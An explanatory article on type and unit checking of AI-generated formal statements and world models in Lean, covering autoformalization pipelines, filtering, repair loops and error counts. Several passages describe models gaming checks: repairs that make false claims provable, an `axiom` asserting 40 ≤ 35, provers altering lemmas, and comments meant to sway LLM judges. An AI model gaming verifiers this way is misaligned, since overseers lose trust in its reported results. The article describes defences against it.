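# Type and unit checking of AI-generated formal specifications and world models

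## What is checked when a machine writes a specification or a model

Type checking and unit checking are two mechanical tests for text in a formal language, such as a program, a mathematical statement or a model of a physical system. A type checker tests whether each expression is the kind its position requires, such as a number or a list. A unit checker tests whether physical quantities are combined consistently, so that no line adds a speed to a distance or treats feet as metres. Programmers and engineers developed both tests to catch their own mistakes. Language models now write formal statements, physical laws and simulation code too, and some of their output contains similar mistakes that look reasonable. People therefore apply both tests to the output before anyone tries to prove something about it or run it.

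### The three parts of a guarantee

One programme of AI safety research relies especially heavily on formal specifications and models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argued that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The *specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces or checks the evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. These terms are also useful outside AI safety. In the broader sense, a specification is any formal statement of what a system must or must not do, a world model is any formal or executable description of the system and its surroundings, and a verifier is the program that checks a proof relating the two.

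A car that travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and brakes at a constant 5 m/s² stops after 20/5 = 4 seconds. Its average speed while braking is 10 m/s, so it covers 40 m. In general, a car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. That formula and the two numbers make up a very small world model. Suppose the specification is that the car stops within 35 m, because there is a crossing 35 m ahead. No proof of this exists, because the car needs 40 m in the model, and a sound verifier will reject any purported proof. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a full-sized example, an automated driving system whose specification is a ranked book of driving rules and whose world model covers the other vehicles, the people nearby, the shape of the road, the time of day and the weather.

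Formal proofs are attractive because they are far easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people can rely on the result without understanding the AI system or even the proof. But the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and the verifier does not check whether the world model or the specification makes sense. If the distance formula is wrong, the verifier will still accept a valid proof, even though it does not describe the real car.

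A footnote in the same paper suggests a way to discount for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, then our credence that a policy proved safe over those steps is safe in the real world should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the bound is about 37%. The bound is useful for a model that is occasionally wrong, but a formula with a missing exponent is wrong at every step, which puts ε near 1 and the bound near 0.

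Critics of the programme mostly attack a different weakness, which is that the text may not match reality. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete symbolic rule sets, and that even if they did, sufficiently accurate data about initial conditions would be very hard to obtain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but concedes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model they are at least written down. For example, the assumption that a car brakes at 5 m/s² may hold on a dry road, but at 3 m/s² on a wet one, the same car needs about 67 m to stop. A University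 of York piece on world models for autonomous systems makes the related point that a deployed system has to keep testing whether its assumptions about visibility or road conditions still hold. A type or unit check can't detect that the road is wet. It can only check, at an earlier stage, whether the text uses speeds, distances and times consistently.

### Types

A formal language gives every expression a *type*, which determines how the expression can be used. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) form the type ℕ, and the real numbers form the type ℝ. Functions also have types, and in some languages so do claims. Lean, the language discussed most below, is a *proof assistant*, a tool for writing mathematical statements and proofs and checking them by computer. Its *type checker* accepts an expression only if every part has the type required in its position. It accepts `20 + 5` but rejects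 `20 + (v ≤ 35)`, which adds a number to a claim. A component called the elaborator does this checking and fills in what the author left implicit, and then a much smaller program, the kernel, rechecks the result. Text that passes is *type-correct*, or informally, it "compiles".

The braking claim might look like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem stops_within_35 (v a : ℝ) (hv : v = 20) (ha : a = 5) :
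    v ^ 2 / (2 * a) ≤ 35 := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces two real numbers and fixes their values. The second is the claim, called the *statement*, and the word `sorry` marks where a proof should go. Lean accepts this text, with a warning about the missing proof, although the statement is false. Type-correctness concerns form, so a false statement can be type-correct, just as the false sentence "Paris is in Norway" is grammatical.

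Types affect meaning, sometimes more than an inexperienced reader would expect. Botta and Jansson, in *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem*, start from the equation *x*² = 1, which has two solutions if *x* is a real number but only one if *x* is a natural number. The equation is written the same way in both cases, so its meaning depends on the declared type of *x*.

Yet ordinary types don't record physical dimensions. Botta and Jansson, a climate researcher and a computer scientist, report that a decade of advocacy had won hardly any climate modellers over to typed functional programming, which they attribute partly to this gap. They write that to a climate scientist, practically every function takes real numbers and returns real numbers, so a type of that form conveys little and doesn't distinguish a length from a time. In one of their examples, a 1961 model by the oceanographer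 Henry Stommel of a vessel of salt water, temperature and salinity are both functions from real numbers to real numbers, so the type checker accepts one in place of the other. The Lean statement above has the same gap. The line `v = 20` gives *v* the value twenty, and the reader has to assume that the unit is metres per second.

### Quantities, dimensions and units

ISO's *Quantities and units* defines a *quantity* as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as a number together with a reference. The reference is usually a *unit*, an agreed amount such as the metre or the foot. NIST's *Guide to the SI, Chapter 7* writes the value of a quantity *A* as {*A*}[*A*], a number times a unit. The number depends on the unit, so 5.7 kg and 5,700 g are the same mass. The *dimension* of a quantity is the kind of thing it is regardless of unit, such as a length, a time, or a length per time.

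Dimensions obey a simple arithmetic. One writes each as a list of exponents over a few base dimensions. For the car, length and time are enough:

- speed *v* is (1, −1), one power of length and minus one of time;
- *v*² is (2, −2), because squaring doubles the exponents;
- deceleration *a* is (1, −2);
- *v*²/(2*a*) is (2, −2) − (1, −2) = (1, 0), a length, since division subtracts exponents and the bare 2 has none.

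A formula is *dimensionally consistent* if it only adds, compares or equates quantities whose lists of dimensional exponents match. A machine can check this with a few subtractions, without knowing the quantities' values. Units need a further check. Three metres and three feet are both lengths, so adding them is dimensionally consistent, but adding the bare numbers gives 6, which is not a length in any unit. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) describes a small programming language with units in its types, where adding metres to feet is a type error until the programmer writes the conversion explicitly. *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (Foster and Wolff, 2023) adds types for quantities to the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, so that only quantities of the same dimension can be equated.

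Quantities with the same dimension can also differ in meaning. For example, ISO treats torque and energy as different kinds of quantity, although they have the same dimension.

The vocabulary also distinguishes a *quantity equation*, which relates the quantities themselves and holds in any units, from a *numerical value equation*, which relates only the numbers and holds only for the units its author had in mind. ISO prefers quantity equations because they don't depend on the choice of units. The Lean claim belongs with the numerical value equations because it uses real numbers without units. `v ^ 2 / (2 * a) ≤ 35` expresses the intended claim only if the reader takes `v` to be in metres per second, `a` in metres per second squared and `35` in metres.

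Human engineers make unit errors too. Investigators traced the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA spacecraft, to ground software that reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds where the interface required newton-seconds, two units of the same dimension. Allen also cites a 2017 survey in which a lightweight detector found unit inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems, and a weather model in which one equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, an error of twelve orders of magnitude.

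### Four ways to prove that the car stops in time

Suppose now that someone gives a language model the sentence "a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 35 m" and asks for a formal statement. Translating ordinary language into a formal language by machine goes by the name of *autoformalization*. The model might return any of these:

| Version | What the model writes for the distance | Result |
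|---|---|---|
| A | *v*/(2*a*) | 2, which is a time in seconds |
| B | *v*²/(2*a*), with the 20 read as km/h | about 3.1 m |
| C | 1/2 \* *v*²/*a*, with *v* and *a* as natural numbers | 0 |
| D | *v*²/(4*a*) | 20 m |

Each of these mistakes is easy to make. Version A leaves out the square on *v*, so it gives 2, which is half the car's stopping time. Version B treats the 20 as km/h, which is about 5.6 m/s, and a car that slow stops almost at once. Version C puts the factor of one half in front and declares *v* and *a* as natural numbers, which seems harmless because 20 and 5 are whole. But Lean drops the remainder when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 becomes 0 and the whole product is 0. Writing *v*²/(2*a*) with the same natural numbers would have given 400/10 = 40, which is correct. Version D halves twice, multiplying half the speed by half the stopping time.

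All four results are below 35, so the claim "the distance is at most 35" is true in each version, and a line of arithmetic proves it. The verifier correctly accepts the proof, even though the car needs 40 m.

A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as its ordinary-language source, and all four versions fail this test. Faithfulness is separate from truth. The source sentence about the car is false, so a faithful translation of it is also false, and nobody can prove it.

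It is hard to define when a formal statement means the same as a sentence, because two competent people will formalize the same sentence differently. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) calls a candidate ε-faithful if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it can be proved equivalent to a statement drawn at random from all those that competent mathematicians would accept as formalizations of the sentence. This definition rightly treats *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ 35 and *v*² ≤ 70*a* as the same claim about a braking car.

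The definition can count an incorrect statement as faithful. Suppose the sentence in the example is "stops within 45 m", which is true. The correct statement reduces to 40 ≤ 45 and version A reduces to 2 ≤ 45. Both are provable, and any two provable statements are provably equivalent, so version A counts as perfectly faithful. Any test that checks only whether two statements are logically equivalent has the same problem. *ProofBridge* (2025), for example, tests for a Lean proof that the generated theorem and a reference theorem imply each other, so it has to rely on limits on the proof search to exclude trivial equivalences. Below, "faithful" has its ordinary meaning, and provable equivalence is evidence for it.

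### When the check runs

Type and unit checks run after the model generates its text and before anyone attempts a proof or starts a simulation. For types, this is already standard practice. Mohammad and Sheikh describe type checking as the dominant check on machine-written statements, sometimes followed by a second check of whether an automatic prover can prove the statement. They call both checks necessary and neither sufficient. *ProofBridge* also distinguishes type correctness, which is straightforward to verify, from correctness of meaning, which is far harder to verify. Units can be checked at the same point if the text records them.

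One reason to run these checks first is that they take few resources. A type checker needs no reference translation or human reader, and it always returns the same verdict on the same text with the same version of Lean and its library, so it can filter many candidate statements. Tests of meaning are slower and less definite. Mohammad and Sheikh's proposed method runs a series of small proof attempts for every candidate, allows up to 30 seconds for each attempt, and records "unknown" when the time runs out. The other common test is to ask a language model, called an *LLM judge*, whether the statement is faithful, but it can give different answers to the same question.

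The order also matters because a proof can make a bad statement look correct. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a training loop in which one model translates mathematics into formal statements and another tries to prove them. A statement that gets a proof, and that helps to prove other statements as its informal counterpart does, counts as a correct transcription and goes back into the training data. The usefulness condition is meant to exclude junk, and it may well do so in a large body of connected mathematics. But an isolated claim about a car has no related statements to help prove, so provability is the only test left, and it selects the wrong statements, since versions A to D all have proofs and the faithful version has none. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a system for formalizing textbook material whose reviewing agents follow the opposite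 rule. A faithful statement counts as progress even if its proof is still `sorry`, and an unfaithful statement has to be reverted even if its proof is finished.

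## Using the type checker to filter and repair generated statements

When Lean rejects a statement, it returns an error message. Pipelines that translate ordinary language into Lean discard rejected candidates or use the error messages to repair them. Most of these pipelines use Mathlib, the community library of formalized mathematics for Lean, so a candidate must be valid Lean and match Mathlib's definitions to compile.

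### Sampling many candidates and keeping those that compile

A model's first translation of a sentence often doesn't compile, but asking again takes little compute, so a pipeline can ask many times. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues developed a three-step method based on this repeated sampling, which they first circulated in 2024 and describe in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025).

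First, the model sees twelve worked translations and produces 50 candidates for the same sentence, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. A script then replaces any attempted proof with `sorry` and the theorem's name with a dummy, because Lean would reject the whole text if the name already existed in Mathlib. Without this cleaning, the checker would reject good statements for reasons unrelated to their content.

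Lean then processes each candidate. The filter keeps those that produce only the warning about `sorry` and removes any that produce an error.

Several candidates usually pass the type checker, and the last step is to pick one. Poiroux and colleagues compared a random pick with three rules based on *self-consistency*, the idea that a model makes many different mistakes but tends to repeat the right answer. Majority voting picks the text that occurs most often. Self-BLEU scores every pair of candidates by how many word sequences they share and picks the candidate that most resembles the others. The third rule groups candidates that Lean can prove equivalent and picks from the largest group. For the braking car, majority voting counts `v ^ 2 / (2 * a) ≤ 35` and `v ^ 2 ≤ 70 * a` as different answers, but the equivalence rule puts them in the same group.

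Poiroux and colleagues tested the method on ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises, each paired with a reference statement in Lean. Human graders decided which outputs were correct. The table gives the percentage correct on the test half of the benchmark, first for a single output and then for 50 samples with the filter and Self-BLEU.

| Model | Single output compiles | Single output correct | Filtered output compiles | Filtered output correct |
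|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.0 | 3.3 | 45.7 | 12.0 |
| Llemma 7B | 29.9 | 10.9 | 88.6 | 29.3 |
| Llemma 34B | 29.9 | 12.5 | 84.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 31.0 | 70.1 | 45.1 |

The gain in correct statements ranges from 8.7 points for Llama 3 8B to 18.4 points for Llemma 7B, a small open model trained on mathematics. Some filtered outputs still fail to compile because none of the 50 candidates for those exercises compiled.

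Most of the gain comes from the filter. On the other half of the benchmark, a random unfiltered sample from GPT-4o was correct 25.7% of the time. Filtering and then picking at random raised this to 43.2%, and Self-BLEU added only 1.6 points. The selection rule matters more for a weaker model. Llemma 34B went from 9.3% to 21.3% with the filter and to 29.5% after adding Self-BLEU. On the test half, however, Self-BLEU did slightly worse than a random pick for Llama 3 8B, the weakest of the four models. Self-consistency works only when the right answer is among the common ones, and a model that is correct 3% of the time also produces the same mistakes repeatedly. The half-point differences between selection rules for GPT-4o amount to a single exercise, so they are weak evidence that one rule is better than another.

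More samples kept helping up to 50, but less than the single-sample results would suggest. About a third of GPT-4o's single samples compiled. If every exercise had the same one-in-three chance, at least one of five samples would compile for 87% of exercises. The measured figure was 47%, and even 50 samples reached only 66%. The failures are concentrated in certain exercises. GPT-4o's statements nearly always compile on some exercises, but resampling does little on others, perhaps because the model doesn't know the name Mathlib uses for a concept.

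### What changed after 2024

GPT-4o's best score was 53.2% in the 2024 version of the work and 45.1% in the version published in November 2025. The share of exercises with a compiling candidate barely changed, from 70.4% to 70.1%, so the model's output was probably much the same and the grading stricter. Meanwhile, Poiroux and colleagues had gone through ProofNet three times, by reading it, by running an automatic prover to see whether its proofs exploited flaws in the statements, and by searching for counterexamples. They found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries and released a corrected version, ProofNet#, which is the one used in the table above.

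The published version also shifts its emphasis from the sampling method to measuring whether it works. Human grading doesn't scale, and the share of statements that compile is a poor substitute, since it correlated with accuracy at only 0.58 across the experiments. The paper therefore introduces BEq+, which counts a candidate as correct if Lean's automatic tactics can prove it equivalent to the reference. On 3,752 human-graded examples, 98% of the candidates that BEq+ approved were correct, but it approved only 48% of the correct ones. It is useful for ranking systems but understates their accuracy. The paper also includes RLM25, a set of 619 statements from six research-level formalization projects, on which models did badly unless they could see the surrounding file.

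Filtering with the type checker is now common. Newer systems extend it, mainly by using the checker's error messages and giving the model access to the library.

### Returning the error message

Filtering discards a candidate that may be one character from correct. The alternative is to send it back to the model along with Lean's complaint. Suppose the model is formalizing the braking car and, instead of using the formula for the distance, describes the car's position as a function of time:

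```lean
theorem stops_within_35 (v a : ℝ) (x : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hv : v = 20) (ha : a = 5)
    (hx : ∀ t, x t = v * t - a * t ^ 2 / 2) :
    x (v = 0) ≤ 35 := by
  sorry
```

Here `x t` is the position in metres after *t* seconds of braking. The last line is meant to say "the position when the speed is zero is at most 35", and a person reading quickly might accept it. Lean reports a type mismatch because the function `x` takes a real number and `v = 0` is a proposition. The pipeline puts the rejected text and this error message into a new prompt that requests a corrected version.

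A good repair is `x (v / a) ≤ 35`, since *v*/*a* is the stopping time. The position at that time is again 40 m, so the repaired claim is false, like the source sentence. But the message only asked for a real number, and the model could satisfy it in other ways:

- `x 0 ≤ 35` compiles. It says that the car is within 35 m of its starting point at the moment it starts braking, which is true and useless.
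- `x v ≤ 35` also compiles. It puts the speed where a time belongs, so Lean evaluates the formula at *t* = 20, long after the car has stopped, and gets −600.

A dimension check would reject `x v`, because `x` takes a time as its argument, but it would accept `x 0`. Either way, the repair loop ends as soon as there are no more errors, and by then the repair has turned the false claim into a provable one.

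There is evidence that models can't simulate the type checker and need the real one. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, showed models short, misleading Lean texts that compile, and asked whether each would compile and what it meant. The models often explained the meaning well but misjudged whether Lean would accept the text. When Yuan and colleagues built their own benchmark, they accordingly used Lean to check the form, and it returned errors until the statement compiled. A different model and a human expert then compared the statement with the source, and a second expert reviewed the result.

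It is less clear how well models use the type checker's messages. *Autoformalization in the Wild* (2025) tested models on real mathematical definitions, which were harder than the competition problems in earlier benchmarks, and found that the models still struggled to correct themselves. Structured refinement improved self-correction by up to 16%.

*Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) trains the model to run the check-and-repair loop itself, calling the Lean compiler as a tool and revising after each reply. The model can also call a group of LLM judges that comment on the statement's meaning and may flag a repair like `x 0`.

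### Giving the model the library

Many errors occur because the model uses a definition that doesn't exist or has another name, which isn't a type error in the narrow sense. A message such as "unknown identifier" shows that the guess was wrong but doesn't give the right name, so the next guess may be no better. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2025) attributes severe hallucination of definitions and theorems to this lack of context.

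Liu, Zheng and colleagues retrieve relevant definitions from the library and give them to the model before it writes. With eight attempts per exercise, this raised the share of ProofNet statements provably equivalent to the reference from 12.83% for the best earlier system to 18.18%. On Con-NF, a set unlike the training material, the share rose from 4.58% to 16.86%. The larger gain on unfamiliar material makes sense, since a model has memorized less of it. In experiments on definitions, supplying context from the library cut errors from undefined names by up to 43%.

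Retrieval can only find what the library contains. Yuan and colleagues collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems and formalized 298 of them in Lean. They deferred the other 23, including problems in Riemannian geometry, because Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state them. A model that must return a statement for such a problem has to invent the missing definitions, and a meaningless placeholder will compile as readily as a real definition.

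### Building the missing types first

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) presents *Theo*, a system for formalizing whole research papers that handles missing definitions in a separate stage. Theo runs on a general coding model, which hands subtasks to specialized agents. One agent extracts the main theorem from the paper, together with everything needed to understand it. Another lists the concepts that Mathlib lacks and orders them so that each definition comes after the ones it depends on. The system translates the theorem only after all of these definitions are in place.

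For each new concept, an agent first writes down some well-known properties that any correct definition should have. Several other agents, working in parallel, each write a definition in Lean and try to prove the properties from it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare these auxiliary lemmas to unit tests. A selection step ranks the definitions by the share of lemmas proved, the verdict of an LLM judge, and length. If none is good enough, the system generates more, since everything later depends on the choice.

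The braking car shows what such lemmas can catch. Suppose a candidate defines "stopping distance" as *v*/(2*a*), with the square missing. The definition compiles, but doubling the speed only doubles the distance, when it should quadruple it. A lemma stating the correct relationship therefore can't be proved, and the candidate is rejected. But *v*²/(4*a*), which gives half the true distance, passes this test. Rejecting it takes another lemma, for instance that the distance equals the average speed times the stopping time. Lemmas test only the properties someone has written down, and a proof can also fail because the prover is too weak.

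The prover could change a lemma to make it easier to prove, so a tool called Claim Check restores the original statement and compiles again. Another tool strips the comments from the Lean text before the judge reads it, because a reassuring comment written by a model might influence the verdict. The judge consists of four separate comparisons by different models. Two compare the Lean text directly with the source. The other two translate the Lean text back into English without seeing the source, and then compare the English versions. One confirmed error is enough to reject the text.

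Soltani Moakhar and colleagues report that Theo formalized the main theorems and proofs of seven papers, that human experts confirmed the translations, and that the work exposed a gap in one published proof. These results are good evidence for the system as a whole, but they don't show how much the auxiliary lemmas contributed compared with the judges and the strong underlying model.

### Assumptions that compile

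A checker also accepts whatever the author declares to be true. In Lean the keyword `axiom` introduces a claim without proof, so a model that can't prove that the car stops in time could write:

```lean
axiom brakes_are_good : (40 : ℝ) ≤ 35
```

and derive the theorem from that. Lean would report no errors. It does keep a record of the axioms behind each theorem, but a pipeline that looks only for error messages won't see it.

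*MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) closes this hole by searching the code for forbidden words. Its pipeline looks for small facts that mathematicians use without comment and that Mathlib lacks. A model proposes these facts directly in Lean, an LLM judge removes those that look mathematically false, a repair loop makes the rest compile, and a prover gets three attempts at each. A proof counts only if Lean reports no errors and the model's own code, with comments removed, contains no forbidden words. The list covers the placeholders `sorry` and `admit` and the keywords `axiom`, `constant` and `opaque`, which can all bring in things that Lean doesn't check. The model may add helper lemmas if it proves them.

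Theo, in contrast, allows axioms, because a research paper cites earlier results without proving them again. Theo represents each of these results as an axiom with a citation attached. Two of the seven papers needed no such axioms. For the others, a reader has to check that each axiom matches what the cited paper proved, since an error there would let Lean accept false conclusions. Citation-linked axioms suit research papers but would make no sense for a library of small facts, where a ban on axioms fits better. Under either policy, something outside the type checker has to decide which assumptions are allowed.

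The order of the stages in MathlibLemma is more questionable. The judge reviews each candidate before the repair loop and is told to ignore errors of form, so that a good idea isn't rejected for a typing mistake. The repair loop then rewrites the statement only to make it compile, and the result goes straight to the prover. The judge might approve the intention behind `x (v = 0) ≤ 35`, and the repair loop could then replace it with `x 0 ≤ 35`, which is never judged. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by reviewing the meaning after the statement compiles, though this can use up repair attempts on statements that the reviewers may then reject.

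The pipeline produced 4,028 compiling statements, of which the provers together proved 1,506. MathlibLemma audited a sample of the unproven statements and found 78% mathematically sound. If the sample is representative, about 550 statements, or one in seven overall, are false or otherwise defective even though they passed the judge and the type checker.

### What the checks cost

Sampling is fast because the 50 candidates share one prompt and the model can generate them in parallel. Poiroux and colleagues report that generating the candidates for a benchmark of 185 exercises took a few minutes on one graphics processor, while checking and selecting took up to an hour on an ordinary computer. Checking and selecting therefore took at most 0.4 seconds per candidate. So for small models, the checker takes most of the time.

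Repair loops take longer for the same number of model calls, because each call has to wait for the previous verdict. They also need a cut-off, since some statements will never compile. Adding judges steeply increases the number of calls. For each new concept, Theo runs several formalizing agents, each of which writes a definition, submits it to the four-part judge, possibly revises it, and then formalizes and attempts the lemmas. The only price that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues give is about $5 per problem on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. That covers only the proofs, because the benchmark supplies the formal statements.

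A less visible limitation is that each type-checking result applies to only one version of Lean and Mathlib. ProofNet began in Lean 3 in 2023, and its statements had to be ported before they could be checked in Lean 4. Changes within Mathlib are smaller and more frequent. One of the twelve worked examples in the prompt that Poiroux and colleagues used calls the dimension of a vector space `FiniteDimensional.finrank`, a name that Mathlib has since replaced with `Module.finrank`. A model that learned the old name will produce statements that fail to type-check against a newer library, although they were type-correct when the model was trained and their meaning has not changed. A published compile rate therefore needs the library version beside it, and a team that upgrades has to recheck its stored statements.

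### Why searching against the checker rewards anything that compiles

Sampling repeatedly and keeping only the statements that compile produces more correct statements, but also more wrong ones. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard sentence, a model writes on average one faithful statement that compiles, four unfaithful ones that compile, and 95 that Lean rejects. With one attempt, the user gets a correct statement 1% of the time, a wrong one 4% of the time, and an error 95% of the time. With 50 attempts, at least one statement compiles about 92% of the time. Only one in five statements that compile is faithful, so choosing randomly among them gives the user a correct statement about 18% of the time and a wrong one about 74% of the time. The user now gets an error, which would have made the failure visible, only about 8% of the time.

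The results on ProofNet# are similar. With Llemma 7B, the system returned a statement that compiled but was wrong for 19% of the exercises with a single output and for 59% with 50 samples and the filter. With GPT-4o, this share rose from 12% to 25%. The share of compiling outputs that were correct fell from 72% to 64% for GPT-4o and hardly changed for Llama 3 8B. Compared with GPT-4o alone, an ensemble of models produced compiling statements for 96% of the exercises (up 26 points) and correct ones for 48% (up 3 points).

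The gap between statements that compile and statements that are correct widens when the sentences are harder to translate. On a set of 50 word problems that came without solutions, the model had to solve each problem before it could state it correctly. With sampling and filtering, Llemma 7B returned a compiling statement for all 50, but only four were correct.

Training has a similar effect to searching. Poiroux and colleagues point out that a model which always outputs the same valid statement would have a perfect compile rate. Such a model would be useless, but training that rewarded only compiling would not favor a better one. Fine-tuning on formal statements can also raise the compile rate without making the statements more accurate, even with no explicit reward for compiling. In the team's tests, a version of Llemma 7B fine-tuned on Lean Workbook, a large machine-generated collection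 of Lean statements, produced single outputs that compiled 39% of the time, against 30% for the original model with worked examples in the prompt. For both models, BEq+ could prove 6.5% of the outputs equivalent to the reference.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones make fewer errors that a type checker can catch. That reduces the need for filtering, but the checker also misses a larger share of the errors that remain. In August 2026, Yuan and colleagues still judged that current models can't guarantee both valid Lean and a faithful translation without help. Researchers now treat compilation as a minimum requirement rather than the goal, and use judges, auxiliary lemmas or human readers to choose among the statements that compile. How well this works depends on whether the second test is independent of the first, and an LLM judge trained on the same kind of text as the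 generator may miss some of the generator's errors.

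## How many wrong statements pass and how many right ones are rejected

A type check can make two kinds of mistake on generated statements. A *false accept* is a statement that compiles but means something different from the source sentence. A *false reject* is a statement that has the right meaning but doesn't compile, for example because the model misspelled a name. The label "false reject" is slightly misleading for Lean, since a prover can't use text that doesn't compile, but the candidate still contains a correct reading of the sentence.

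### The four outcomes

Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, counted both the wrong statements that Lean accepted and the right ones it rejected. They used DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, to translate the 186 exercises in the test half of ProofNet# into Lean. For each output, they recorded whether Lean accepted it and whether it had the same meaning as the reference statement. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a different company, judged the meaning. It compared statements that compiled with the reference under a strict standard, and judged whether the others would match the reference once their errors of form were fixed.

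The table shows the counts for a single output per exercise and for a repair loop that returns Lean's error messages to the model up to three times.

| Outcome | Single output | With repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles, right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles, wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Doesn't compile, right meaning | 61 | 41 |
| Doesn't compile, wrong meaning | 14 | 4 |
| Wrong share of accepted statements | 14% | 7% |
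| Right share of rejected statements | 81% | 91% |
| Share of wrong meanings caught | 47% | 29% |

Among the single outputs, Lean accepted 111 statements, of which 16, or one in seven, had the wrong meaning. It rejected 75, of which 61 had the right meaning. It therefore caught 14 of the 30 statements with a wrong meaning, slightly more than the 12 or so that would have been caught by rejecting statements at random at the same rate of 40%. Overall, 84% of the outputs had the right meaning, compared with 86% of those that compiled, so knowing that a statement compiles is almost no help in judging its meaning. The same was true with the repair loop, where Lean rejected 24% of the statements and caught 4 of 14 wrong meanings, while random rejection would have caught between 3 and 4.

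With only 30 wrong meanings in the sample, the 47% could easily be anything from 30% to 64%, and the share of accepted statements that are wrong, 14%, could be anything from 9% to 22%.

### What the repair loop changed

The loop raised the number of good statements from 95 to 131. Most of the gain, 23 statements, came from outputs that already had the right meaning. Only their form needed correcting, which error messages are meant to help with.

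The number of accepted statements with a wrong meaning fell from 16 to 10. The repair run got 14 of the original 16 right, but it also produced 8 new wrong ones, on exercises where the single output had been correct or had failed in some other way. Dai and colleagues describe the 14 as rescued, but error messages can't have rescued them, because all 14 had compiled the first time and Lean returned no errors for them. The model probably wrote a different first answer in the second run, or Opus judged a similar text differently. Another method draws four samples and keeps the first that compiles, without ever showing the model an error message. It got 11 of the 16 right, which also suggests that the model often translates an exercise correctly after mistranslating it once. The drop from 14% to 7% is poor evidence that repair improves meaning without a second run of the single-output method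 to show how many verdicts change by chance.

Dai and colleagues tested a third method, in which the model fills in a typed intermediate record instead of writing Lean directly. The record has five fields: the libraries to import, the namespaces to open, the objects with their types, the hypotheses, and the conclusion. For the braking car, the objects would be two real numbers *v* and *a*, the hypotheses *v* = 20 and *a* = 5, and the conclusion the inequality about the distance. A program of about 30 lines then translates the record into Lean, always in the same way. If Lean returns an error, the model corrects the record rather than the Lean text.

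All three methods got 75% to 76% of the statements to compile, and each recovered 23 of the 61 statements that had failed only on form. With the intermediate form, 50.5% of the statements compiled without repair, 72.0% after one repair, 74.7% after two and 75.3% after three, so most of the benefit came from the first repair.

Repaired statements were also wrong more often. Of the 94 statements that compiled at the first attempt, 5 (5%) had the wrong meaning, compared with 6 (15%) of the 40 that needed one repair. Eleven wrong statements are too few to be conclusive, but a difference in this direction is what one would expect if some repairs satisfy the type checker but lose the intended meaning, as `x 0 ≤ 35` did in the braking example.

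The remaining false rejects are hard to eliminate. Of the 46 statements that never compiled with the intermediate form, 39 had the right meaning. Sixteen exercises failed on form with every method. The usual cause was a wrongly guessed Mathlib name, a problem that retrieval from the library addresses. In one exercise about solvable groups, the model wrote `Solvable` instead of `IsSolvable`, then responded to the error message by changing the syntax of a different argument.

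### Errors in the reference answers

Two of the statements marked wrong were probably right. One exercise asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ + 1/*n* is not an integer. The reference statement instead adds up *n* copies of 1/(*n* + 2), which gives *n*/(*n* + 2). DeepSeek's statement had the correct sum, so Opus marked it as different from the reference. In the other exercise, the reference has "*p* divides 0" where it should have "*p* is a zero divisor". Everything divides 0, so that half of the reference is always true.

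Both mistakes remained in the benchmark after Poiroux and colleagues had gone through it three times. Without them, 13% of accepted statements are wrong for single outputs and 6% with the repair loop. Dai and colleagues argue that reference errors account for nearly all the wrong statements that persist, since no other exercise came out wrong under every method. That is true of persistent errors, but someone who runs one method once still gets about eight wrong statements that compile, and can't tell which ones they are.

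### Three ways to judge meaning

All these counts depend on who decides what a statement means. Most studies replace human graders with one of three substitutes.

The first is an LLM judge, whose instructions vary between papers. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10, on which a statement that compiles but lacks a key hypothesis gets 4 to 6. A statement counts as faithful only if it compiles and scores at least 9. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) has two judge models look for missing or added assumptions and for changes to numerical values, units, variable domains and quantifiers, and allows them to answer "uncertain". Tests of such judges have mostly used olympiad and undergraduate material, so *MathAtlas* (2026) adds 200 compiling graduate-level statements and definitions for testing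 them.

*Tree-edit distance* compares a statement with a reference statement without using a language model. A program turns both into trees, with operators as branches and variables and numbers as leaves, and counts how many nodes it must delete, insert or rename to turn one tree into the other. Dai and colleagues used a version that converts this count into a similarity between 0 and 1, and treated 0.5 or more as a match.

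The method measures a formula's form, which is only loosely related to its meaning. The braking claim `v ^ 2 / (2 * a) ≤ 35` has nine nodes. Mistakenly leaving out the square deletes two of them, while rewriting the claim as `v ^ 2 ≤ 70 * a`, which is equivalent for positive *a*, takes three edits. By this simple count, the wrong formula is closer to the reference than the right one, and both are close enough to pass.

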